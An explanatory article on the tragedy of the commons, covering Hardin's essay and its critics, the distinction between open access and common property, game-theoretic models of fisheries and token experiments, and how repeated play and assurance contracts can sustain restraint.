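# The tragedy of the commons and multipolar traps: why individually rational choices cause collective harm, and what prevents it

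## What is a tragedy of the commons?

A tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each act sensibly in their own interest. The name comes from the American ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which also gave the standard example of a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps everything the animal sells for, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but everyone who uses the pasture shares that loss, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. The herdsman therefore gains by adding the animal, and then by adding another. The same is true for every other herdsman, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

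Grass on an unfenced pasture is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep users out and that what one user takes is no longer there for others. Timber in an open forest and fish in the sea are also common-pool resources. Economists distinguish these from three other types of goods. A loaf of bread is a private good, because its owner can lock it up and what one person eats is gone for everyone else. Free-to-air television is a public good, because it is hard to exclude viewers and one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. A cinema is a club good, because it can easily keep people out, but one person watching the film doesn't use it up for others.

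The herdsman makes a choice that is bad for the group because other people bear part of the cost. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who takes it. Hardin didn't include a payoff table, but a small one makes the logic exact. Suppose two herders each earn 5 from the animals they already graze. An extra animal earns its owner 3 but destroys grazing worth 4, a loss the two herders share equally.

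| | B holds back | B adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 6 |
| **A adds an animal** | A gets 6, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B doesn't add an animal, A earns 6 by adding one and 5 by not. If B adds one, A earns 4 by adding and 3 by not. So A does better by adding an animal, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both add one and each earns 4. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A herder who alone withdrew the extra animal would drop from 4 to 3. The joint optimum, the set of choices with the largest total payoff, is for neither to add an animal, which yields 10 in total rather than 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice is to defect (here, to add an animal) whatever the others do, though all prefer mutual cooperation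 to mutual defection.

There is a tragedy only if the total loss from an extra animal exceeds the gain to its owner. Hardin's own figures don't meet this condition, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 would leave the herders as a group no worse off. In the table, the gain is 3 and the total loss is 4, so a single owner of the whole pasture, who would bear the full loss, would not add the animal.

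### An old idea with a new name

Aristotle observed in the *Politics* that people take least care of what the most people own in common, because each thinks mainly of his own interest. In *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833), the English economist William Forster Lloyd illustrated the problem by comparing a private pasture with a common. If a man adds cattle to his own field, what they eat "is all deducted" from the food of his original stock (quoted in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*), so he gains nothing if the field is already full. On a common, the deduction is spread across everyone's cattle. Wolloch (2018), in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*, reads the example as a simile in an argument about child labour and the condition of the working class. According to Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, writers in Lloyd's time already knew the idea well and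 were applying it to overpopulation.

The first full economic analysis of the tragedy of the commons was about fisheries. Two American government biologists had described the main idea in 1919, in a report on Alaskan salmon that Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes at length. They wrote that competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever fish one canner spared for spawning. The economist H. Scott Gordon then developed the theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954). He traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no rent, meaning no value to its users beyond what their effort could have earned elsewhere. The sea is rich enough to yield a great deal, but if anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until they use up the surplus, which Gordon said "is why fishermen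 are not wealthy".

Gordon and Hardin differ on what counts as the tragedy. For Hardin it was physical ruin, with herds growing "without limit". Gordon's fishermen stop adding effort once it no longer pays, which may happen while there are still plenty of fish in the water, but by then they have lost the rent. Karpoff considers Gordon's account more general, and he is right on this point, because it covers both the pasture that herders strip bare and the one that survives but earns nobody a living.

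Hardin cited Lloyd but not Gordon, as Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello point out in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (2019). Economists took little notice of Hardin for about a decade, and the few who did mostly thanked him for an apt phrase. Outside economics, the essay became canonical. Feeny and colleagues (1990) found that some writers treated its conclusion as a scientific law, and they quote an educator who wanted everyone to read it. Karpoff counted more than 46,000 citations by 2021.

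### Population, conscience and coercion

Hardin's essay was about human population, a subject that many who cite it leave out. He thought overpopulation had no technical solution, meaning one that requires changes only in the techniques of the natural sciences and not in values or morality. Better wheat would not solve the problem, because a finite world can support only a finite population. The herdsman in his example represented parents. In a welfare state, Hardin argued, parents who have many children do not bear the full cost of them, since everyone born has an equal claim on shared resources. He therefore denied that families have a right to decide their own size, a right that some thirty nations had affirmed through the United Nations in 1967.

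Hardin's analogy between children and cattle is looser than it seems. Karpoff reports an objection from the journalist John Tierney that a cow earns its owner money, whereas parents have to feed, house and educate a child largely at their own expense. How closely children resemble cattle on a common depends on how much of their cost falls on other people, which Hardin did not estimate.

Hardin rejected appeals to conscience on Darwinian grounds. People who ignore a plea to have fewer children have more of them than people who heed it, and so supply a larger share of the next generation. If children take after their parents in this, whether through genes or upbringing, each generation contains fewer people who will heed the plea. He therefore called conscience "self-eliminating", and claimed that the same holds whenever society asks someone exploiting a commons to show restraint.

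That last step is the weak one. People who ignore a plea to have fewer children leave more descendants, but a herdsman who overstocks a pasture gets richer without necessarily having more children or more imitators. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, from whom Hardin took the argument, also thought the process might need hundreds of generations. Hardin had a second objection that does not depend on heredity. He wrote that a person who hears an appeal to conscience receives two messages, one that others will condemn him if he refuses and another that they will privately think him a simpleton if he complies. The payoff table supports this, since the herder who holds back alone gets 3, the worst result in it. Hardin later conceded in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that shame can restrain people in groups of fewer than about 150.

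Hardin instead recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He scribbled the phrase into his lecture just before delivering it, he recalled in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998). It sounds harsher than most of his examples, which include parking meters, taxes and the law against robbing banks, and he required the consent of a majority of the people affected. He thought private property would also work for a pasture, but nobody can fence the air, so pollution called for laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, Crowe (1969) replied that this assumes that people share enough values to agree on the coercion, that the state can enforce it, and that the regulated industries will not capture the regulator.

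Hardin's politics have been criticized more heavily than his economics. In his 1968 essay, he wrote that in a just system, people "biologically more fit" to be custodians of property and power would inherit more of it. In a 1974 essay on "lifeboat ethics", he argued against aid to poor countries and immigration from them. In 1994 he signed a newspaper statement on intelligence that discussed average differences in IQ between racial and ethnic groups. Critics have called him a racist and a eugenicist, and Jacobin's *The “Tragedy of the Commons” Is a Dubious, Right-Wing Concept* (2023) dismisses the story of the herdsman as an "ecofascist fable". The charge has a solid basis in what Hardin wrote about people, but it doesn't refute his reasoning about the pasture, which Gordon had already worked out for fisheries without relying on any view about who should have children.

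### Open access and common property

A criticism more damaging to the theory concerns the word "commons". Frischmann and colleagues find two errors in Hardin's use of it. One is that he confused a resource with the way people govern it. A pasture is a resource, while "open to all" is a rule, or the absence of one, about who may use it. The same pasture could belong to a farmer, the state or a village, and the grass would be just as scarce in each case. Calling the pasture itself a commons, and then saying that commons end in ruin, attributes the ruin to the resource when it results from the lack of a rule limiting its use.

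The other error was to treat two forms of governance, open access and common property, as one. Under open access, anyone may use a resource and no rule limits how much. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource and can exclude outsiders and set rules for its members. Hardin described open access but drew his conclusion about commons in general. Economists had been making the same mistake for years, as Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) complained in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*. Roman lawyers had separate terms for what nobody owns (*res nullius*) and what a community owns (*res communes*), yet economists applied the second label to fish on the high seas, which belonged to no one. Gordon, for example, used "common-property resource" in his title.

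The distinction matters because removing some users of a limited resource may not stop overuse if those who remain have no secure claim to it. Even two boats will race for fish if neither has a secure claim to any of them. In 1976 the United States claimed the waters out to 200 miles from its coast, and supporters of the measure expected fish stocks to recover once foreign fleets had gone. But any American could still fish in most of these fisheries, and overfishing continued. This puzzled officials who, according to Karpoff, knew Hardin's work but not Gordon's.

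Karpoff prefers private, tradable rights, but exclusion does not require private ownership. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, villagers divided some of their common forests into private woodlots and left others undivided. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that the woodlots were generally too small to manage well and declined until governments intervened, while some of the undivided forests became models of good forestry.

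### The English commons

England, where Lloyd set his example, had common property of this kind. Buck (1985, often cited as Cox) points out in *No Tragedy on the Commons* that a common was open only to people who had inherited or received a right to use it. Manor courts oversaw those rights, and Winchester (2008) describes in *Statute and Local Custom* how local grazing customs became written village byelaws.

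On European commons, according to Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, owners could graze their animals only in daylight and between set dates, and each needed enough feed of his own to keep them at night and through the winter. If this still left too many animals, each user got a quota, such as 1 horse, 2 cows, 10 hogs and 6 geese, a practice the English called stinting. It is less clear how early stinting became general. *Fallacy of the Commons*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes stinting as "almost universal" by the late Middle Ages, but Winchester and Straughton (2010), in *Stints and sustainability*, chart its growth from about 1600, which suggests that many commons adopted it later.

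*Co-operation and conflict*, a history of the politics of English common land, records disputes ranging from gossip and petty violence to lawsuits and rebellion. In a passage that the Hampton Institute quotes, Buck called the centuries of communal management "a triumph". That seems too strong, because Buck also lists widespread abuse of the rules among the reasons for the system's decline, along with land reform and the industrial revolution. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny that overgrazing played any part in enclosure, the process by which landlords turned commons into private land. Lords wanted the land for sheep and more intensive farming, and they often evicted the peasants without compensation. Historians may go on arguing over the mix of causes of the decline, but the commons lasted for centuries. Frischmann and colleagues cite Buck and the economist Carl Dahlman for this record. In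 1975 England and Wales still had 1.5 million acres of commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented working commons in many other countries.

Hardin later narrowed his claim. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy*, he said in *New Scientist* in October 1988 that his title should have been "The tragedy of the unmanaged commons", though retellings often give the word as "unregulated". Ten years later, he wrote in *Science* that, judging from his critics, the paper's weightiest mistake was omitting "unmanaged". He accepted that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves, but still held that ruin was inevitable there. He added that a managed commons meant either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves no obvious place for a village that runs its shared land itself.

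## Why does each user take too much?

The two herders in the payoff table could only add one animal or hold back, but most users of a shared resource choose an amount, such as how many days to fish or how much water to pump. Economists have a standard model of that choice. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) traces it to Gordon's article and to a 1955 article by Anthony Scott, another fisheries economist. Economists can use it to calculate how much the users will take, how much rent they lose by taking it, and how the loss grows with the number of users.

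### A single season

Suppose n users each divide their effort between the shared resource and other work, say in a factory, that pays a fixed wage. Let x be the effort one user puts into the resource and X be everyone's total effort. The first unit of effort earns A more than the wage. Every further unit, whoever supplies it, lowers what every unit earns by a small amount b, because the boats are chasing the same fish. A unit of effort therefore earns A − bX more than it would in the factory, and the total rent is X(A − bX).

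A sole owner would choose the X that maximizes this total. One more unit of effort brings in A − bX, but it also takes b from each of the X units already at work, a loss of bX. The total stops rising when the gain equals the loss, at X = A/(2b). This is the joint optimum, and the rent there is A²/(4b).

Now let n users decide separately. Each one's rent is x(A − bX). One more unit still brings in A − bX, but the user subtracts only the loss on his own x units, and ignores the loss on everyone else's. He stops when A − bX = bx. If the users are all alike, X equals nx, and solving for X gives the equilibrium:

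X = nA / (b(n + 1))

With one user, total effort is at the joint optimum. As the number of users n grows, total effort approaches A/b, twice the optimum. At that level a unit of effort earns exactly the wage, so the rent is zero. This is Gordon's result for open access.

Substituting the equilibrium X into X(A − bX) gives the rent that survives, nA²/(b(n + 1)²). Dividing this by the largest possible rent, A²/(4b), gives a share of 4n/(n + 1)². In this model, the share depends only on the number of users, n, so a rich fishing ground loses the same fraction of its rent as a poor one with the same number of users.

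### Eight users, 36 tokens

One set of numbers for this model has become the standard example in experiments. EconPort's *Investment Game* describes it, and *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) still uses it. Eight people each receive some tokens. A token kept out of the shared resource earns 5. If X tokens are put into the resource, the group earns a total of 23X − 0.25X², which is divided in proportion to the tokens each person put in. The first token earns about 18 more in the resource than outside it, so A is 18 and b is 0.25.

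| | Total tokens in the resource | Group's return from the resource | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint optimum** | 36 | 504 | 324 |
| **Equilibrium of eight users** | 64 | 448 | 128 |
| **Open access** | 72 | 360 | 0 |

Each person puts in 4.5 tokens at the optimum but 8 in equilibrium. The equilibrium rent is 128 out of a possible 324, or 39.5%. The group also gets less out of the resource with 64 tokens than with 36, as if eight boats fished for 78% more days and caught less fish in total.

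Nobody stays at the optimum of 4.5 tokens each because each person gains by adding more. If one person adds a token while the others stay at 4.5, his rent rises by 7.625 and the other seven lose 7.875 between them. The group loses only 0.25, but the other seven have the same incentive, and the losses mount as they follow it. By the time the total reaches 64, a person who withdraws one token loses 0.25 and raises the others' combined rent by 14. He has no reason to do this unless something such as a corrective tax makes him pay for the harm.

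Each person's best choice in this game depends on what the others do, so it is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. His best choice is half the gap between 72 and the number of tokens the others put in, so if they put in less, he should put in more. If one of the eight stops using the resource, perhaps out of conscience, the other seven do best by raising their combined use from 56 tokens to 63. The total falls by only 1 token, although one person gave up 8. The same arithmetic helps explain why American waters stayed overfished after the foreign fleets left, since fishing became more attractive to the remaining boats.

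### The effect of numbers

The share of rent that survives falls quickly as the group grows.

| Number of users | Use, as a multiple of the optimum | Share of possible rent kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 89% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 4% |

Two users do fairly well, because each bears half of the damage he causes. Six users lose just over half of the rent. Reducing the number of independent boats is therefore unlikely to fix a fishery by itself, since a cut from 100 boats to 20 would still leave more than four-fifths of the rent lost.

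These percentages assume that returns fall in a straight line, but overuse occurs whenever the average return on effort falls as total effort rises. An extra unit then adds less to the group's return than the average unit earns, because it lowers what the other units bring in. A sole owner considers what the extra unit adds, while the owner of one boat among thousands considers what the average unit earns, since almost all the damage falls on other boats. A user who supplies one-eighth of the effort gives a weight of one-eighth to what the extra unit adds and seven-eighths to what the average unit earns. In the example, at 64 tokens, the average token earns 7 while an extra token reduces the group's return by 9. Seven-eighths of 7 less one-eighth of 9 is 5, the outside return, so the eight users stop there.

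*Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result with a formula that looks different, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two models are equivalent. The paper gives each of two users the payoff ln(x) + ln(K − X), where K is the size of the common good. In equilibrium each takes a third of K, though both would be better off taking a quarter. The payoff equals the logarithm of x(K − X), which is the rent formula with A equal to K and b equal to 1. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which choice a user likes best, so the equilibrium is the same.

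### The fish war

The analysis so far has ignored future catches. Fish left in the water breed, so a user who holds back this year may catch more next year. This gives even a selfish user some reason to hold back. Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied two users who share a stock and both look ahead in *The Great Fish War*.

In their model, next year's stock is whatever remains after this year's catch, raised to a power a between 0 and 1. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. If a is 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5 by the next year, and a remainder of 0.81 grows to 0.9. Each user's satisfaction is the logarithm of his catch, so a 1% increase adds the same satisfaction whether his catch is large or small. A discount factor d, below 1, measures his patience. If d is 0.9, satisfaction next year counts for nine-tenths as much as satisfaction now.

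Each user then weighs a fish caught today against a fish left to breed. Suppose that every user always takes a fixed fraction of the stock. If the remainder is 1% larger this year, next year's stock and catches are a% larger, those of the year after are a²% larger, and so on. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives ad + (ad)² + (ad)³ + ..., which sums to ad/(1 − ad). So a 1% larger remainder is worth ad/(1 − ad) times as much to a user as a 1% larger catch today. He does best when one more fish is worth the same to him in the boat as in the water, and that happens when

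remainder = own catch × ad/(1 − ad)

The rule is the same for a sole owner and for each of many users. What differs is that each of the many compares the remainder with his own catch alone. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the multiple is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A sole owner therefore leaves 0.82 fish for every fish he catches, and 45% of the stock stays in the water. Two users also leave 0.82 fish for each fish that *one* of them catches, which means 0.82 for every two fish caught, and only 29% stays. Ten users leave 0.82 for every ten, or 7.6%. For n users the share left in the water is

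ad / (n(1 − ad) + ad)

In the long run this hurts the users as well as the fish. With a = 0.5, the stock at the start of each season settles at the same percentages of its natural level, 45% for the sole owner and 7.6% for the ten users. The ten users together then catch only 28% as much per year as the sole owner would, while two users would catch 83% as much. The sole owner is a little impatient, so he leaves 45% of the stock rather than the 50% that would give the largest permanent catch.

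Even users who plan ahead take too much, because others will catch some of the fish they spare. Levhari and Mirman assume that each user responds to the current size of the stock and ignores how the others behaved in the past. With two users and the numbers above, each takes about 35% of whatever stock he finds. If one leaves an extra fish, the other will therefore take about a third of the resulting increase next year.

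Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, tested this explanation by having the two users commit at the start to a schedule of future catches, so that neither could respond to what the other left. The overuse disappeared, and the two together left as much as a sole owner would, because a user who spares a fish keeps all of the benefit when the other's catches are fixed. These users are therefore worse off when they know the state of the stock. If they also remember each other's past catches, threats of retaliation can restore some or all of the restraint.

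Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishers for catch plans and hold them to those plans, which might need less policing than quotas. They restrict the idea to cases where there is no uncertainty and one user's catch doesn't affect the price another gets. The no-uncertainty condition rules out most fisheries, because fish stocks vary a good deal from year to year. A schedule of catches fixed years ahead could do great damage after a bad breeding season.

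### Overuse and collapse

Overuse means taking more than the joint optimum, while collapse means that the stock goes to zero. Neither model so far can produce a collapse. The static model has no stock, and in the fish war a tiny stock recovers very quickly. With a = 0.5, for example, a remainder of 0.01 grows tenfold in a year. Users can reduce such a stock to a very low level but never to zero.

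A stock can collapse only if its growth rate is limited when it is small. In the simplest case, whatever the users leave multiplies by a fixed factor g each year, which corresponds to setting a = 1 in the formula for the share they leave. A sole owner then leaves a share d, so the stock shrinks every year if g is below 1/d. With n users it shrinks if g is below 1 + n(1 − d)/d. If d is 0.9, a sole owner runs down any stock that grows by less than 11% a year before harvesting. Two users run down a stock that grows by less than 22%, and ten exhaust even one that doubles every year. A stock that grows by between 11% and 22% a year therefore increases under a sole owner but is driven to extinction by two users. Amir and Nannerup work through the two-user case. Their paper swaps the equations for committed and uncommitted users, but its catch rules give the figures here.

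Even a sole owner can profit from depleting a resource, which matters because people often recommend private ownership as the cure for overuse. The mathematician Colin Clark analysed this case in 1973. Suppose an owner's fish are worth 1 million and grow by 4% a year, while money in the bank earns 8%. Leaving the stock intact and selling the growth brings in 40,000 a year, while catching everything at once and banking the proceeds brings in 80,000 a year. An owner who cares only about income will catch every fish, provided that the last ones are still worth the cost of catching. Whales and other slow breeders are the obvious species at risk, because their growth is slow relative to the return on other investments. This depletion is not a tragedy of the commons, since no one is harming another user, but it may still be a loss to people who wanted the species to survive, because the owner's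 income doesn't depend on their wishes.

The second condition often fails, because fish become harder to find as they grow scarce. This raises the cost of fishing, which is why Gordon's fishermen may stop with plenty of fish still in the sea. Rising costs also complicate the theory. Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, compared cooperating and competing fleets in a fishery where the size of the stock affects the cost of fishing and boats can enter or leave. He found several possible equilibria in each case, so he could not say in general that competition leads to too many boats and too few fish, although it does in the simpler models.

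*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) presents a model in which a shared resource can survive any number of selfish users. The model has one "responsible" population and several "greedy" ones, which might be countries that share a sea. People in the responsible population have an incentive to consume less when the resource runs low, and their restraint lets it recover, up to some maximum rate. In the greedy populations everyone consumes heavily, and each government chooses only how heavily. Each government's payoff is its rate of extraction times the level at which the resource eventually settles. If the greedy populations together extract faster than the responsible one can restore, the resource falls to zero and they all get nothing.

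That threshold restrains the greedy governments because none of them gains by pushing the total past it. Vahmian and Paarporn find exactly one equilibrium in which the resource survives and all the greedy populations extract at the same rate. How much of the resource remains as more greedy populations join depends on the responsible population. If people there still do better by consuming little when the resource is almost gone and those around them consume little, the resource settles above zero however many greedy populations there are. In the paper's illustrations, it settles at 28% of its full level if this incentive is strong and at about 9% if it is weak. If people would do better by consuming heavily instead, the resource dwindles towards zero as greedy populations multiply. Even where it survives, each greedy population's payoff shrinks towards zero because more of them share the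 total.

When there are many greedy populations, a surviving resource is exactly at the threshold, where it could settle anywhere between zero and the levels just given, depending on where it started. Vahmian and Paarporn assume it settles at the highest of these levels. They also set aside infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone. If the other populations together already extract more than the threshold, no government can save the resource by holding back, so none has a reason to try. The model therefore shows that survival is possible in equilibrium but gives little reason to expect it. *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* reports that laboratory groups that ran a real risk of destroying their resource destroyed it every time, even when a safe equilibrium was available.

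### Which assumptions matter

The static model deliberately leaves out rules. Ostrom calls it an "institution-free" baseline, in which identical users know exactly how total effort affects returns and choose their own effort independently. Some of these assumptions make the outcome look better than it might be. Users who don't work out their own effect on returns, and add effort whenever the resource pays more than the wage, will invest a total of 72 tokens even if there are only eight of them.

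The model also assumes that users have the means to overuse the resource. If each of the eight had only 4 tokens, they could put in at most 32 in total, less than the optimum of 36. A pasture with few animals or a sea with small boats may be open to everyone without harm, until the herds grow or someone builds a trawler. Above 8 tokens each, extra capacity should make no difference, because nobody wants to use it. This prediction fits the results poorly. Ostrom (1998) reported in the conference version of the same paper that groups with 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum, close to the predicted 39.5%, but groups with 25 earned −3%.

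The assumption that does the most work is that users care only about their own payoff. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* includes a version in which each user also gives some weight, γ, to every other user's payoff. Total use in equilibrium becomes

X = nA / (b(n + 1 + γ(n − 1)))

If γ is 1, users value each other's gains as much as their own, and this is the joint optimum. Much smaller weights also have a large effect. Eight users who count each other's gains at a tenth of their own put in 59 tokens instead of 64 and keep 58% of the rent instead of 39.5%. At a weight of one-half, they keep 92%. Ill will has just as strong an effect. If each user counts another's gain as a loss to himself one-tenth as large, the group keeps only 14%.

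## When can self-interested users restrain themselves?

The eight users who put in 64 tokens instead of 36 play only one season. If they play the same game season after season, each can make his restraint depend on how the others have behaved, so a user who cheats now may lose something later.

### The trigger strategy

The simplest rule of this kind is a trigger strategy. Each user puts in 4.5 tokens, his share of the joint optimum, as long as everyone else does. If anyone puts in more, everyone switches permanently to 8 tokens each, the single-season equilibrium.

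Suppose one user considers cheating. The other seven put in 31.5 tokens between them, so his best choice is half the gap between 72 and 31.5, or 20.25 tokens. This earns him a rent of 102.5 that season, against 40.5 for holding back. In every later season he earns 16 instead of 40.5. He therefore gains 62 once and loses 24.5 a season from then on. With a discount factor of d, losing 1 in every later season is worth d/(1 − d) today, so cheating doesn't pay if

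24.5 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 62

This holds when d is at least 0.72. For n users, each earns A²/(4bn) by holding back, A²(n + 1)²/(16bn²) in the season he cheats, and A²/(b(n + 1)²) in equilibrium. The same comparison then gives

d ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1)

| Number of users | Lowest discount factor | Same limit as an interest rate per season |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 18% |
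| 100 | 0.96 | 4% |

The interest rates in the last column equal the shares of rent that survive in the one-season equilibrium, because both are 4n/(n + 1)². The groups that lose most from overuse therefore also need the most patience to avoid it.

The figure for a hundred users is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a cheat can multiply his effort fiftyfold and capture a quarter of all the rent the resource could yield. Few boat owners could do that. If each of the hundred could at most double his effort, a discount factor of 0.51 would be enough.

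The threat is credible because once the others put in 8 tokens, putting in 8 is also each user's own best choice. In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, by threatening to revert to that equilibrium.

### Good and bad outcomes

Friedman's result also applies to very unequal arrangements. Suppose seven of the users put in 2 tokens each and the eighth puts in 22. The total is still 36, but the seven earn 18 each and the eighth earns 198. The seven would earn only 16 each if the arrangement broke down, so with a discount factor of about 0.97 they will accept it.

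The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it, goes further. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on him. On a commons that minimum is very low, because the others can overuse the resource until it yields no rent. Eight patient users could therefore settle on almost 9 tokens each, which is worse for all of them than the one-season equilibrium, if each expects the others to punish him for using less. Such punishments may also hurt the punishers, so players must threaten anyone who fails to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a potentially endless series of threats, each backing up the one before.

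Repetition thus makes restraint possible without making it likely. Users still have to settle on one of many possible arrangements, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing among them.

### What weakens the threat

If everyone knows which season is the last, everyone cheats in it because nobody can punish them afterward. What users do in the season before then can't affect the last one, so they cheat in that season too, and by the same reasoning they cheat in every earlier season. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the chainstore paradox and notes that it makes repetition oddly unimportant. People do often cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance that another is irrational and will return cooperation for its own sake, which makes a reputation for cooperating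 worth having. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a suitable choice of irrationality can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows, so this explanation doesn't narrow down the possible outcomes much either.

Restraint suffers less when users don't know which season will be the last than when they do. Users multiply the discount factor by the chance of another season. Eight users with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain the optimum if that chance is at least 80%.

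The users also have to notice cheating. If they catch a cheat with probability q in any season, his expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition for the eight users becomes 24.5 × qd/(1 − d) ≥ 62. They need to catch him at least 28% of the time if d is 0.9, and at least 63% if d is 0.8. In laboratory experiments, too, what participants knew about each other's actions affected how much they cooperated (Janssen 2013, *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*).

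Noise creates the opposite danger, that users will punish the innocent. Bad weather can also cause poor catches, and if users mistake a bad season for cheating one year in twenty, the trigger strategy will end an honest arrangement after about twenty years on average. A shorter punishment limits the damage. With d at 0.9, a cheat loses 76 over four seasons at 8 tokens, more than the 62 he gained, and everyone can then return to 4.5 tokens.

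Users of a fishery can threaten cheats with something worse than ordinary overuse. In *Cooperation in the commons*, Polasky, Tarui and colleagues (2006) designed a punishment that makes a cheat fish at a loss from a depleted stock for long enough to reduce the total value of his future fishing to zero. This threat can sustain the joint optimum if users are patient and there are few enough of them relative to the stock's growth rate. In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, Tarui, Mason and colleagues found that restraint is still possible when users cannot see each other's catches, for some combinations of discount rate, growth rate, price and number of users.

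Turnover is a problem because a fisher about to retire has a last season, even if the fishery carries on. *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options* (Tarui 2004) models villagers who work when young and live in old age on what the next generation gives them from its harvest. A young villager who takes too much can expect to receive nothing later. This threat can sustain restraint across generations, again if users are patient and few and the resource is large compared with their capacity to harvest it. It depends heavily on the old having no other support, which is true in the model because villagers cannot save. Access to outside product markets or small loans can make cooperation collapse in the model, while access to outside jobs does not.

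### Contracts made in advance

Users who cannot count on future punishment may be able to change the payoffs before anyone acts. One way is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A person who helps build a successful dike gets 900, one who stays home while others build it gets 950, and one who works on a dike that ends up too low loses 100.

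People may stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free ride. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up, nobody risks the 100, but people can still gain by free riding. If the mayor requires everyone to turn up, free riding becomes impossible, since the town floods if anyone refuses. Even then, a person who expects others to refuse has no reason to walk to the town hall. If the walk takes a little effort, this is a stag hunt, a game in which each person does best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by defecting if they do not.

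The eight token users could sign a similar pact, under which each puts in 4.5 tokens provided that all eight sign. That would raise each user's rent from 16 to 40.5. The condition that all must sign is the weak point, because the other seven have a reason to go ahead even if one refuses. By keeping to 4.5 tokens they would earn 22.8 each, still more than the 16 they earn without a pact, while the one who refused would earn 102.5. So a user may well refuse and gamble that the others will go ahead. The enforcer must therefore be willing to cancel the pact if anyone refuses to sign, and must police everyone's use once all have signed.

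Tabarrok's own invention, the dominant assurance contract, deals with the fear that others will refuse. An entrepreneur offers to produce a public good if enough people agree to pay for it, and promises a bonus to those who agreed if too few do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a person who would pay $80 for a good worth $100 to him. Suppose everyone's agreement is necessary. If he refuses, he gains nothing. If he agrees, he gains $20 when everyone else agrees and the bonus when someone else refuses. Agreeing is his best choice either way, so everyone agrees and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

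This result requires the entrepreneur to know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok also considers a large group whose private values for the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The entrepreneur's most profitable contract then succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that profit grows only with the square root of the number of consumers. Tabarrok wrote that it grows in proportion to the number, but his profit formula supports the square root. With 100 people, the formula gives an expected profit of about 2 on a good worth about 50 to them in total, which leaves little to pay for an expensive good.

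Bonuses have nevertheless worked fairly well in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten people two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects worth about 600 to the group. With an ordinary refund, 43.5% of projects reached the target. A 20% bonus on refunded contributions raised this to 60.5%, and a bonus only for contributions made in the first minute raised it to 67%. A later experiment by the same team, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closer to the problem of the eighth user who won't sign. Owners decided whether to sell assets for a joint project, and those who held out could earn more if enough others sold. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as those without. In Jacobson and Spraggon (2025),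 *No Refund, No Problem*, however, almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds made only a small difference.

Tabarrok assumes that a court will make the entrepreneur pay the bonus. For a dike or a bridge, that may be enough enforcement, because people contribute once and everyone can see the result. A contract to fish less would also need someone to check the catch for as long as the contract lasts.

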